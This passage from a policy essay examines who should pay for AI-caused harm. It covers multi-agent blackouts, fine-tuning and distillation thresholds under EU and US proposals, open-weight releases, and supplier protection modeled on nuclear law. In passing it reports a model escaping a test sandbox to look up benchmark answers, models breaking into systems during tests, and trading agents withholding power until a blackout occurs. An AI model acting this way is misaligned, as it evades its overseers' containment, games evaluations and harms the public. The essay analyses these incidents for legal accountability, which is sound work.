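The test is hardest to apply when no single agent causes the accident. Suppose three electricity companies trade power and run their equipment with AI agents, each built on a different developer's model. On a hot evening, one agent shuts down a generator to avoid a loss. As prices rise, another holds back the power in its batteries to sell later at a higher price. The third does the same, and a region of five million people loses power. Each agent pursued the goal its owner had set, and none would have caused the blackout alone.

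Making "the developer" liable doesn't settle who pays, because there are three developers. Trout's nuclear-style proposal doesn't include a way to divide a loss among them. The ARCH Act's joint liability applies to developers in the same chain of development, but these models may have been developed independently. Buiten and colleagues note more generally that connecting systems from different makers increases the risk of cascading failures, and that it may be unclear who was responsible for making sure the systems worked together safely.

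Joint and several liability among the three developers would compensate the victims if at least one developer could cover the loss, but it would do less to prevent the blackout. Suppose any one developer could spend $4 million to make its agent recognize the cascade and release power, which would prevent $10 million in expected losses. If each developer expects to bear a third of the damages, spending the $4 million would save it only about $3.3 million, so none of them would do it. They could agree to share the cost, but competitors that don't know their agents will meet are unlikely to negotiate beforehand.

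The electricity grid operator may be the least-cost avoider, even if it uses no AI. It can see what all three companies are doing and could order them to release power in an emergency, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. But none of the main proposals for AI liability would make the grid operator pay.

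## When modifying a model moves responsibility

A rule that makes the developer pay is based on the assumption that the developer made the model that did the harm, but often the developer made only an earlier version. In the water-treatment case, the model might have calculated doses correctly until the fine-tuner trained it on a manual with the wrong units. A law that assigns liability to the developer at release would still make it pay.

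Under nuclear law, modifying a plant rarely makes it unclear who is liable. A utility can replace every pump in a power station and remain its operator, because the license stays with the site. An AI model isn't tied to a site, and a customer can modify its own copy without telling anyone.

Customers can also change how a model behaves without altering the model itself. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways to change a model's behavior from light to heavy. The light changes include writing careful instructions, adjusting a setting such as the randomness of the answers, and having the model use the customer's own documents. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model's parameters. The heaviest change on their list is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Even light changes can be dangerous. In one of their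 examples, a model that helps with factory maintenance puts workers at risk because it draws on outdated manuals.

A law that makes modifiers responsible has to define how much modification is enough. Some lawmakers measure the computation used to make the change, and others consider whether the original developer could have foreseen the change.

### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and offers it in Europe under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies the model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) tried to fill that gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly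 changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indicator of such a change.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuner in the water-treatment case used 10²² operations, it added 0.01% to the original training. It would need roughly 3,300 times as many to reach the threshold.

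Yet 10²² operations can pay for a lot of training. The guidelines include a rule of thumb for some large language models:

computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10²² operations are enough to train it on about 17 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. That is more text than 100,000 novels contain.

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation. It reasoned that the original provider of a high-risk model can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification would change the risk. It acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the threshold and said it might change its approach as the technology develops.

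If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company modifying the 10²⁶ model would then reach the threshold with a tenth as much computation, just because the developer had kept its figure secret. It is odd for a modifier's duties to depend on how much the developer discloses.

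The guidelines also leave open who is responsible for modifications below the threshold. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider apparently remains responsible for these, even when somebody else makes them, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. The AI Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes, so Orrick advises providers to demand reports, audit rights and indemnities by contract. It is also unclear whether several small modifications by one company count together toward the threshold. A company that fine-tunes a model every few months, using 10% of the original computation each time, might therefore become a provider with the fourth round or might never become one.

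California's legislature had passed a similar test in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would have become a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

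For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the Californian and European thresholds are nearly the same. For a model trained with ten times as many, the European threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵ unless a state agency changed it.

SB 1047 was meant to leave lesser modifications with the original developer, which would have had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not pose unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Those derivatives included unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill's main thresholds imply a price of about a dollar for every 10¹⁸ operations, so the 10²²-operation fine-tune would cost around $10,000. The cost condition looks like a drafting mistake, because it would have excluded nearly all ordinary fine-tuning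 from the clause. A court might have covered some of it under another clause, on copies combined with other software.

Neither test determines who compensates victims. SB 1047 assigned safety duties, which California's Attorney General could have enforced in court. The European Commission says in its FAQ that its guidelines aren't legally binding and apply "solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws". A modifier that meets the Commission's test has to document its changes and, if the original model had systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks of the new one, but these duties don't include compensating victims.

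Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive. This would keep the two laws consistent, but if the one-third compute threshold were the only test, a fine-tuner would almost never be liable. They therefore propose a test that combines compute with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases a risk.

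### What a little training can do

The computation used to modify a model can be a poor measure of the effects that harm victims. A developer's safety training is usually a small part of the total computation used to train a model, so there is little reason to think undoing it would take a third of that total.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams et al., 2025) warns that companies that modify models can create or amplify risks by making a model more capable or by compromising its safety features, and concludes that this can make rules for the original developers ineffective. Lawyers at DLA Piper, writing in *Technology's Legal Edge*, report that they have seen institutions fine-tune downloadable models on fairly small datasets and quickly change their capabilities materially. This observation comes from legal practice, not a controlled measurement, but it is consistent with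 the paper's warning.

A test could measure the change in behavior directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, describes comparing what the model can do before and after modification, or comparing its answers to individual questions. It also discusses proxies such as the amount of computation and data. Direct comparison comes much closer than these proxies to what a liability court needs to know. But a company can't be sure how the model will behave until after training, whereas it can calculate its computation beforehand. A test based on behavior would therefore make it harder for the company to know what insurance to buy.

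### Distilled and merged models

Distillation makes counting computation even less reliable. Suppose a company spends 10²⁴ operations training a small model to imitate the 10²⁶ model. Under the guidelines, the company doesn't have to count the original's 10²⁶ operations, only its own training and the computation used to generate private training examples, which might be modest. The small model could therefore stay below 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, even if it had learned some of the original's most dangerous abilities. The Commission can still individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg would go further and presume that a distilled model has the original's capabilities unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

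The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, takes the opposite approach by including distillation in its "chain of development", so the developer of the original model can be liable for what the distilled model does. That is reasonable if the developer sold the right to distill its model, but much harsher if a rival did so against its wishes. The developer could then argue that its contribution was too remote.

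Merging combines the parameters of two or more existing models and may take very little new training. The Commission counts the computation behind all of them toward the merged model's total, but that doesn't identify which one is the "original" for the one-third test. If a model merged from two others does something dangerous that neither would have done, each developer can truthfully say its own model was safe. The ARCH Act would make both jointly liable if both were frontier developers, while the company that merged the models might owe nothing under the Act.

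### Asking what the developer could foresee

The laws that do decide who pays victims rely mainly on foreseeability. Under the Senate text of the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. bill that lets deployers stand in for missing developers, a deployer becomes liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product. The text defines this as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count.

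The original developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification, and victims can still sue it for carelessness in the design or warnings. If the wrong units in the manual combined with the original model's known weakness in arithmetic to cause the overdose, the modification wasn't the sole cause.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis's companion bill to the ARCH Act for the Future of Life Institute, treats a company that makes a "substantial alteration" to a model as the manufacturer, in place of the developer, for the harm the alteration causes. To qualify, the alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and it must be the proximate cause of the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't qualify, nor does any modification that the developer knew, or should have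 known, releasing the model would make possible.

The EU's Product Liability Directive has a comparable rule for products modified outside the manufacturer's control. If product safety law already defines which changes are substantial, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A modifier might cite the Commission's one-third line as the relevant definition, but the Commission has said its guidelines don't extend to other laws, which is a strong counterargument.

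Foreseeability is the better test for damages because it gives the original developer a reason to prepare for the modifications it expects. But it can also make a modifier less likely to be liable as a developer the better known its dangerous modification is. For example, developers can reasonably anticipate that some people will try to remove models' safeguards, because this is well known in the industry. Removing them therefore might not be a substantial modification under the AI LEAD Act, and the modifier would not become liable as a developer on that ground.

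Victims could also accuse the modifier of intentional misuse, or argue that it was a developer all along, since the bill counts anyone who "designs" a product as a developer and its definition of "design" includes fine-tuning. If courts accepted the second argument, the bill's definition of substantial modification would hardly matter for fine-tuners.

Tsalidis's bill handles this better because it can hold more than one company liable. A company that fine-tunes a frontier model for resale can be jointly liable as a distributor even if the original developer is still the manufacturer. The bill also directs courts to consider whether the developer's safeguards were reasonably robust against removal through fine-tuning, so both companies have a reason to be careful.

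The table shows how each rule applies to the water-treatment fine-tune, assuming that the fine-tuner used 10²² operations, spent $10,000, had the developer's permission and sells the result under the developer's brand.

| Rule | Fine-tuner | Original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines (duties only) | Not a provider, since 0.01% is far below a third | Apparently still responsible |
| SB 1047 (vetoed, mainly duties) | Not a developer | Unclear, because the fine-tune was too cheap |
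| AI LEAD Act | Not liable for a substantial modification, but arguably a developer | Liable if its model was defective or it was careless |
| Future of Life Institute product bill | Jointly liable if the model was defective and the fine-tuning helped cause the harm | Still a manufacturer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable as a manufacturer if the change was substantial | Liable if its own model was defective |

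### The fine-tuner missing from the ARCH Act

The ARCH Act's chain of development includes only frontier developers, which must have crossed the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Within that group, it expressly covers "any developer that conducted material fine-tuning" and companies that use other kinds of training to make a model more capable. The company that used 10²² operations falls below the threshold, so it is exempt however dangerous its changes were.

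The original developer would still be strictly liable if its contribution wasn't too remote, so victims could still be compensated despite this gap. But the developer might have to pay the full amount itself. The Act lets a developer seek contribution from "other responsible developers", which doesn't include a small fine-tuner, and it voids contracts that would require one to reimburse the developer. Other state law might let the developer recover some money, but the Act itself gives a reckless fine-tuner no reason to be careful.

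Victims lose out if the original developer falls outside the Act. One company might train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and another might use a further 10²⁵ to make it far more capable of attacking computer networks. Neither company's training run exceeds the threshold. If the modified model disabled a region's hospitals, nobody would be strictly liable under the Act, and the victims would have to prove negligence or find another claim.

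The companion bill doesn't require the threshold to be met, so any company that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. Copying that definition into the ARCH Act would close the gap but cover too many companies. A hospital that kept a downloaded model on its own servers might "control" it and become strictly liable for an unlimited amount. A better fix would be to add a separate category for companies whose modifications materially increase a model's ability to cause catastrophic harm, however much computation they used.

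### Three ways to assign the loss

Lawmakers could hold the original developer and the modifier jointly liable, presume that the original developer is responsible unless it proves otherwise, or let the two companies transfer responsibility through a public register.

Joint liability protects victims best when the fine-tuner is poor, because they can still collect full damages from the developer. The developer pays for a mistake it may not have made, but it often has some control over what others do with its model. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They expect such rules to be needed because the companies that modify models are too numerous and varied to regulate easily. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers is especially well placed to restrict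 changes. The Commission treats control over the parameters as an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

A rebuttable presumption means victims don't have to work out which company's training caused the accident. Tsalidis's bill already works much like this, since a developer that blames a substantial alteration has to prove both the alteration and its role in the harm. Hacker and Holweg describe a comparison that could provide evidence, in which investigators give the modified model and the original, if someone has kept it, the same task. If the original calculates the correct dose and the fine-tuned version doesn't, the fine-tuning probably caused the error.

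This comparison works less well when somebody has removed a safeguard. The original model might refuse a request to attack a water plant and the modified one might carry it out, but the attack would still use abilities that the developer built. Both the developer and whoever removed the safeguard contributed to the harm, and no experiment can determine how much of the blame each deserves.

The presumption can also hurt victims. If the developer in the $2 billion water-treatment example proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm, it no longer counts as the manufacturer, and the residents may be left with the fine-tuner's $10 million. A legislature could avoid this by using the presumption only to decide what the companies owe each other. The developer would pay the residents first, and could then recover from the fine-tuner whatever it proved the fine-tuner owed. The developer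 would bear the risk that the fine-tuner couldn't pay, which gives it a reason to check its customers' finances and insurance before letting them retrain its models.

A registered transfer would come closest to nuclear law, where a public authority identifies the operator before any accident. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications to help companies comply with the rules. A legislature could also use such a database to transfer liability. A company that wanted to take over a heavily modified model would register it, accept strict liability for any catastrophe the model caused, and prove that it had enough insurance. Victims would keep their claim against the original developer until the company had done all three.

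The insurance requirement would be essential, because without it a developer could transfer its riskiest models to a shell company with no money to pay damages. Even with affordable insurance, few fine-tuners would volunteer, because they would become liable for hidden flaws in a model they hadn't built. Their insurers would probably insist on access to the original developer's test results.

The Commission's one-third threshold could be a useful trigger for compulsory registration. At SB 1047's implied price, modifying the 10²⁶ model enough to cross it would cost about $33 million, so few companies would have to register, and most of them could afford insurance. The original developer would still have to pay first for the mistakes of an unregistered company, such as the one that spent $10,000 fine-tuning on machinery manuals, and would probably recover little of the money.

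## Open weights and the missing operator

A register of modified models can list only the companies that come forward. After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, retrain the model and run it without telling anybody. If one of those copies causes a catastrophe, the developer may know nothing about that copy, and investigators may never find the person who ran it.

Suppose a developer publishes a frontier model that is good at hacking. A stranger downloads it, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and runs it on private machines to attack a city's water plant. The stranger deserves most of the blame but will probably never pay anything.

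### What the developer gives up

If the stranger had used a hosted model, the developer might have stopped the attack, or at least traced it. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of what it would need to do either. Each loss also removes one of the facts that let nuclear law name an operator.

The developer loses custody of published weights, because copies can be in thousands of places at once. Forkast puts the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and says people can run copies on machines with no internet connection. Nuclear law can hold the last operator that had a fuel rod liable because only one operator can have it at a time, but the developer of an open-weight model and everyone who downloads it all have the weights.

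The developer of an open-weight model also lacks logs of what the model does on other people's computers. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching records of its own test runs. If someone else had been running those models on their own computers, the records would have belonged to that person. Nuclear investigators can manage without such logs after a release of radioactive material because reactors are at fixed sites, so they know which plants to check.

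A developer can fix a hosted model for every customer overnight, or switch it off. With an open model, the developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. A nuclear regulator can order a license holder to shut down a reactor, but a developer could not obey an order to recall weights that other people have already copied.

Finally, the developer no longer knows who is running the model. A hosted model has accounts and payment records, but people can download weights anonymously. Nuclear law depends on a public authority naming the operator before any accident, and no authority could name users whom even the developer can't identify.

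### When nuclear material leaves the site

A similar problem arises in nuclear law when fuel leaves a plant by truck or ship. Under the Vienna Convention, the operator that sends the fuel stays liable until the time it agrees with the receiving operator in a written contract. If they haven't set a time, liability passes when the receiving operator takes charge of the fuel. *Nuclear Liability in Transport* (2026), a guide from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, gives the same rule for journeys between countries that belong to the same nuclear treaty.

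The carrier normally gets a certificate for the journey. Under Article III of the IAEA's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), the certificate gives the liable operator's name, address and amount of insurance, and includes a public authority's statement that the company is an operator.

This system could work for a private sale of model weights. A developer could license its weights to a bank under a contract that sets when liability passes, and a certificate could name the bank and its insurer. But when a developer publishes its weights, there is no receiving operator. If lawmakers copied the nuclear rule exactly, the developer would be permanently liable for every copy.

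The sender also stays liable when a thief takes fuel in transit, because a thief is not an operator and so no other operator has taken charge of the fuel. The IAEA's explanatory texts on the Convention (2020) say that an operator can't escape liability by blaming another person's act, even one it could not have foreseen or avoided. *Nuclear Liability Laws*, a paper on the transport of nuclear material, says that terrorism does not in itself excuse an operator either, though war and insurrection do.

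Article VI(2) of the original treaty, the *1963 Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, limited this by barring claims more than 20 years after the material was stolen, lost, jettisoned or abandoned. The 1997 amendments deleted that paragraph. Victims now have 30 years from the accident to claim for death or injury, and normally ten for other damage. An operator bound by the amended text could therefore be liable for an accident with fuel that disappeared half a century earlier.

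However, the nuclear liability treaties exclude finished sealed radioactive sources, which manufacturers make for hospitals and factories. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took one from an abandoned clinic, and four people died. *Nuclear Liability Laws* explains that the treaties exclude these sources because the manufacturer loses control of a source when it sells it, not because the risk is low. The paper argues that making the manufacturer strictly liable for an accident years later would offend "any accepted notions of justice or equity".

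Developers of open models could make the same argument, since they lose control of a model when they publish it. But regulators can require a hospital that buys a radioactive source to hold a license, and the IAEA's expert group on liability recommended that countries require insurance before licensing the most radioactive sources. The manufacturer can therefore transfer its source to somebody able to take responsibility for it, while a developer that publishes weights gives them to everybody, including people no regulator would approve. In this respect, published weights are more like abandoned fuel, for which the operator remains liable, than a source sold to a hospital.

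### How good and how common open models are

All this matters more because open models are capable. The UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Tests of hacking ability fit the same pattern. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers still concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

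Moonshot AI has since released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

Nobody can say how many derivative models exist, because people who modify a downloaded model don't have to tell anyone. Published versions can be counted, but a company or criminal that retrains a model for its own use has no reason to publish the result. K3.1 Pro is itself a derivative, since Moonshot made it by training K3 further.

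American companies have adopted Chinese open models for ordinary commercial reasons. In July, the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote to DoorDash that such models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customization, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In April, they had opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). Their November report found that both startups and large companies were adopting the models and warned that removing them later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Some government departments ban Chinese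 models, but private companies may use them, according to a CNBC story quoted by Slashdot.

The report's examples show that American victims may struggle to collect from the developer behind an American product, but not how common this is.

### What a releaser can still control

A developer has its best chance to prevent harm before it publishes the weights. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were these:

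| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cut shows that a developer can measure a danger and reduce it before release. But it removed only about a tenth of the model's successes, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Someone with suitable training material might also be able to restore what Moonshot left out.

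The developer also controls when the weights are released. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on October 23 and planned to publish the weights by November 4, so it had at most twelve days to watch how people used the model while it could still cancel the release. A developer that faced liability for the release might wait for months, studying attempted misuse in its logs and giving the owners of vulnerable systems time to fix them.

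License terms are less useful. A developer can forbid dangerous uses, and a company with lawyers will probably comply, but someone attacking a water plant will ignore the terms.

### Making the releaser pay

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act treats publishing weights as the risky act. Under section 5(d), a frontier developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" that occurs within five years of the release and results from any use of the weights or of any model derived from them. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury.

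This works well when the attacker is anonymous. The people whose water supply failed wouldn't have to find out who ran the model, and the developer couldn't defend itself by blaming the attacker if the attack was foreseeable. An attack on infrastructure is surely foreseeable if the developer's own test shows that the model can exploit most of the flaws it is given. But that gives developers a reason not to run the test. The incentive is weaker for open models than for closed ones because outsiders can test published weights themselves, but by then the weights can't be withdrawn.

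The five-year limit lets insurers stop worrying about an old model after a fixed date. It is much shorter than the 20 years in the original Vienna Convention. A five-year-old model will usually be far behind the newest ones and may face much better defenses. But it will be as capable as it was at release, and many water plants run very old software.

The drafting needs work. Section 5(d) applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines, though it presumably means a frontier model. More seriously, the bill may treat a developer more leniently for publishing its weights than for having them stolen. Section 5(b) makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no five-year limit and no mention of foreseeability. If thieves copied a closed model and used it in an attack eight years later, the developer could still be liable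 unless the developer's contribution was too remote. If the developer had published the same weights, section 5(d) would apparently have released it from liability after five years. A court could avoid this result by reading the two sections as separate grounds for liability, but then the five-year limit would achieve almost nothing.

The clause works badly when the developer is abroad. The Act covers foreign companies, because it applies whenever the harm affects a resident of the state or somebody there can use the model. But if the victims of the water-plant attack won a judgment against a Chinese developer, they would still have to collect the money. Members of the Vienna Convention must enforce each other's final judgments, with few exceptions and without reopening the case, but no such treaty exists for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast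 Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and calls the foreign developer's responsibility "legally unsettled".

Michael Kratsios, the U.S. government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, victims of an attack by K3 who couldn't collect from Moonshot could sue Anthropic, because the ARCH Act's chain of development covers distillation. Anthropic ought to win by arguing that its contribution was too remote, but the bill doesn't guarantee it.

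### Making whoever runs the copy pay

Making the user of a model liable avoids the problem of suing a foreign developer. If an American utility runs a Chinese model and the model shuts down half the grid, the victims can sue the utility, which has a known address and probably has assets and insurance.

The utility also has the control that the developer gave up, since it holds its own copy of the model, can keep logs, and can switch the model off. It may be the only party able to contain the model. Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the developer of a downloaded model can't stop such an escape. A hospital that rents an agent can object that it can't inspect what the developer built. That objection is weaker for a company that has downloaded the weights, because it can test the model for as long as it likes before connecting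 it to anything.

Another reason to hold commercial users of foreign models liable is that a free model looks cheap partly because nobody has agreed to pay for the harm it causes. If only developers were liable, an American developer would have to add the cost of its liability to its prices, while a foreign developer beyond the reach of the courts could ignore it. Companies that wanted to save money would switch to the foreign model, and other people would bear the risk. The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule would correct some of this by making deployers liable in place of developers that victims can't reach. The ARCH Act has no such rule, so victims of the grid failure would have to prove the utility's negligence.

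A legislature could borrow from the rules for radioactive sources and require a license and insurance only for the most dangerous uses, such as running a frontier model in a power station or a water plant. People who run a model at home for help with their homework would not need either.

An anonymous attacker won't apply for a license or buy insurance and, even if arrested, would hardly have enough money to compensate a city. A rule that made only the user liable would therefore leave victims of deliberate attacks with nothing, and those attacks are a large part of the worry about open models.

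### Exempting open releases

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption is meant to protect volunteers and researchers who share their work. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product and sells it, the manufacturer, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the software.

This result is reasonable for the water-treatment assistant that gave the wrong doses. If the assistant's maker had used a free model from a university, the residents could still claim against the maker, which chose the model and earned money from it.

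Moonshot would struggle to claim the exemption. It sells access to its models, so a court could easily decide that it publishes weights as part of its business. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* also calls K3's license restrictive, while the Directive's preamble describes open-source software as software people can freely use, change and pass on. But losing the exemption only makes a developer liable in principle. European victims would still have to collect from a company in China, or find an importer or representative in the EU, and a downloaded model may have neither.

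The exemption is more troubling when a hobbyist takes a powerful open model, removes its safeguards and uploads the result for free. The hobbyist may have done more than anyone except the attacker to make an attack possible, yet the Directive would probably not apply. A claim based on fault might succeed under national law, but a hobbyist is unlikely to have much money to pay damages. The ARCH Act would not make the hobbyist liable either, because it covers only frontier developers.

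The attack on the water plant shows another limit, because no manufacturer sold the attacker a product containing the model, so no company can take the exempt developer's place. The victims would also have to prove the model was defective, and a model that competently follows its user's instructions might not be.

The EU's AI Act has a better design. It exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A liability law could similarly exempt free releases, except those of models capable of causing a catastrophe.

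### Copies that nobody can trace

The table applies all three approaches to the hardest cases.

| Who pays | Developer is abroad | User is anonymous | No log identifies the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The releaser (ARCH Act) | Liable, but victims may be unable to collect | Victims don't need to find the user | Victims must still prove whose model it was |
| Whoever runs the copy | Victims don't need the developer | Nobody to sue | Nobody to sue |
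| Nobody, if the release was non-commercial (EU Directive) | A company that sold a product containing the model | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

No approach works for the case in the last column. If police seize the attacker's computer, they can compare the file on it with published weights and identify the model. If they don't, they may have only the damaged control system and some malicious code that several open models might have been able to write. They might not even be able to prove that the attacker used AI.

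The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman blamed her cancer on a drug that her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not tell which company had made the pills. The court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, unless a company could prove that it hadn't made those pills.

That solution depended on the pills being practically identical, so a company that sold a tenth of them had created about a tenth of the danger. Open models differ widely, and one with few users might be the one criminals prefer. Download counts also don't include the copies people pass on.

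A fund could pay victims without settling the question. Developers and large commercial users would contribute, and victims could claim once investigators concluded that an AI system had caused the harm, even if the investigators couldn't tell which one. Foreign developers would have no reason to contribute unless their own governments made them. Tran considers pooled compensation across borders and finds that rivalry between states is an obstacle.

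### The case for open release

A liability rule that stopped all open releases would do real damage. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms can adapt one to their needs and avoid depending on a few developers that might raise prices or withdraw a product. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, and network defenders can use the same tools as attackers.

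The developer collects very little of this value, but it could charge each customer of a hosted model for some of the risk. Strict liability therefore discourages open releases more than hosted services, and Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence accounts for benefits to others is especially strong for open models.

But a negligence rule leaves victims uncompensated whenever the developer was careful. If a release is worth much more to the public than the harm it risks, the government could promise to cover part of the damages, as it did for reactor owners in 1957. That would let the release go ahead and still compensate the victims. It would also force officials to decide whether they believed the developer's estimate of the benefits.

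Supporters also argue that blocking one release achieves little when similar models are already available. For example, an attacker who couldn't get K3.1 Pro could have used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on the same test in Moonshot's figures. This is a good defense for a model that clearly lags behind others. But if it applied generally, every developer could excuse its release by pointing to a rival's, and the abilities of freely available models would keep rising with nobody responsible. It also doesn't apply to the developer that releases first. A law could deal with this by making liability depend on whether the release gave attackers a significant ability they could not already download.

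The hardest objection for American lawmakers is that strict liability would mostly affect American releases. If it persuaded American developers to stop publishing weights, companies that wanted open models would rely even more on Chinese ones, and victims would find it harder to collect from the developer. The House chairmen want to build up American open models for national security, and liability for releasers would make that more expensive. A legislature that adopts such liability would therefore also need to make large businesses liable for harm from the foreign models they run, because those businesses would otherwise have a reason to choose a developer that nobody can sue.

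## Whether to shield cloud, chip and other suppliers

Running a frontier model takes more computing power than most people own, so someone who attacks a water plant with a downloaded model may well rent the machines. The cloud provider may then be the only company that dealt with the attacker, and it can probably pay damages. A rule modeled on nuclear law would still protect the provider from victims' claims, as nuclear law protects the maker of a faulty reactor valve. Whether AI suppliers should get the same protection depends partly on why nuclear suppliers got it.

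### Why nuclear suppliers got protection

According to Abraham, American companies in the 1950s wanted to sell reactors in Western Europe without facing claims over accidents outside the United States. The 1959 Harvard report concluded that the easiest way to protect them was to abolish victims' claims against suppliers. In *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, Faure and Vanden Borre (2008) consider this the main reason the nuclear treaties adopted legal channeling.

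The Harvard report argued that suppliers lose control of their goods on delivery. It also warned that victims might sue suppliers instead of operators because suppliers had more money. Protecting suppliers, it argued, would keep costs low, avoid litigation and encourage investment. Critics expected protected suppliers to become careless. The report replied that operators would choose only suppliers with the best safety reputations, since operators would have to pay for any accident.

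The financial argument explains why suppliers wanted protection, but victims are better off if they can sue a rich supplier. Shielding suppliers is fair only if the operator's insurance can pay victims instead.

The argument that reputation keeps suppliers careful is better, because a utility that buys a reactor has engineers who can judge the seller's work. But serious reactor accidents are so rare that a supplier could cut corners on safety for decades and keep a good reputation.

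Faure and Vanden Borre object that legal channeling removes the liability that would make suppliers careful, even though suppliers can influence the risk. It saves some of the cost of overlapping lawsuits, but they doubt the saving is worth it. They prefer the American rule, economic channeling, because it saves similar costs while keeping suppliers legally liable. Under that rule, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays.

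They probably overstate how much the American rule does for safety. If the operator's policy covers the valve manufacturer's damages, the manufacturer pays nothing unless the insurer can recover the money from it. Otherwise, it risks little beyond losing customers if a court finds that its valve was defective.

The original reason for protecting nuclear suppliers may also no longer hold. Ameye (2010), in *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, calls channeling "an oddity of nuclear liability law" and asks whether the companies that design and build reactors should still escape liability now that the industry is no longer new. Ameye consulted operators and builders, but too few replied to support statistical conclusions.

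### India's supplier liability law

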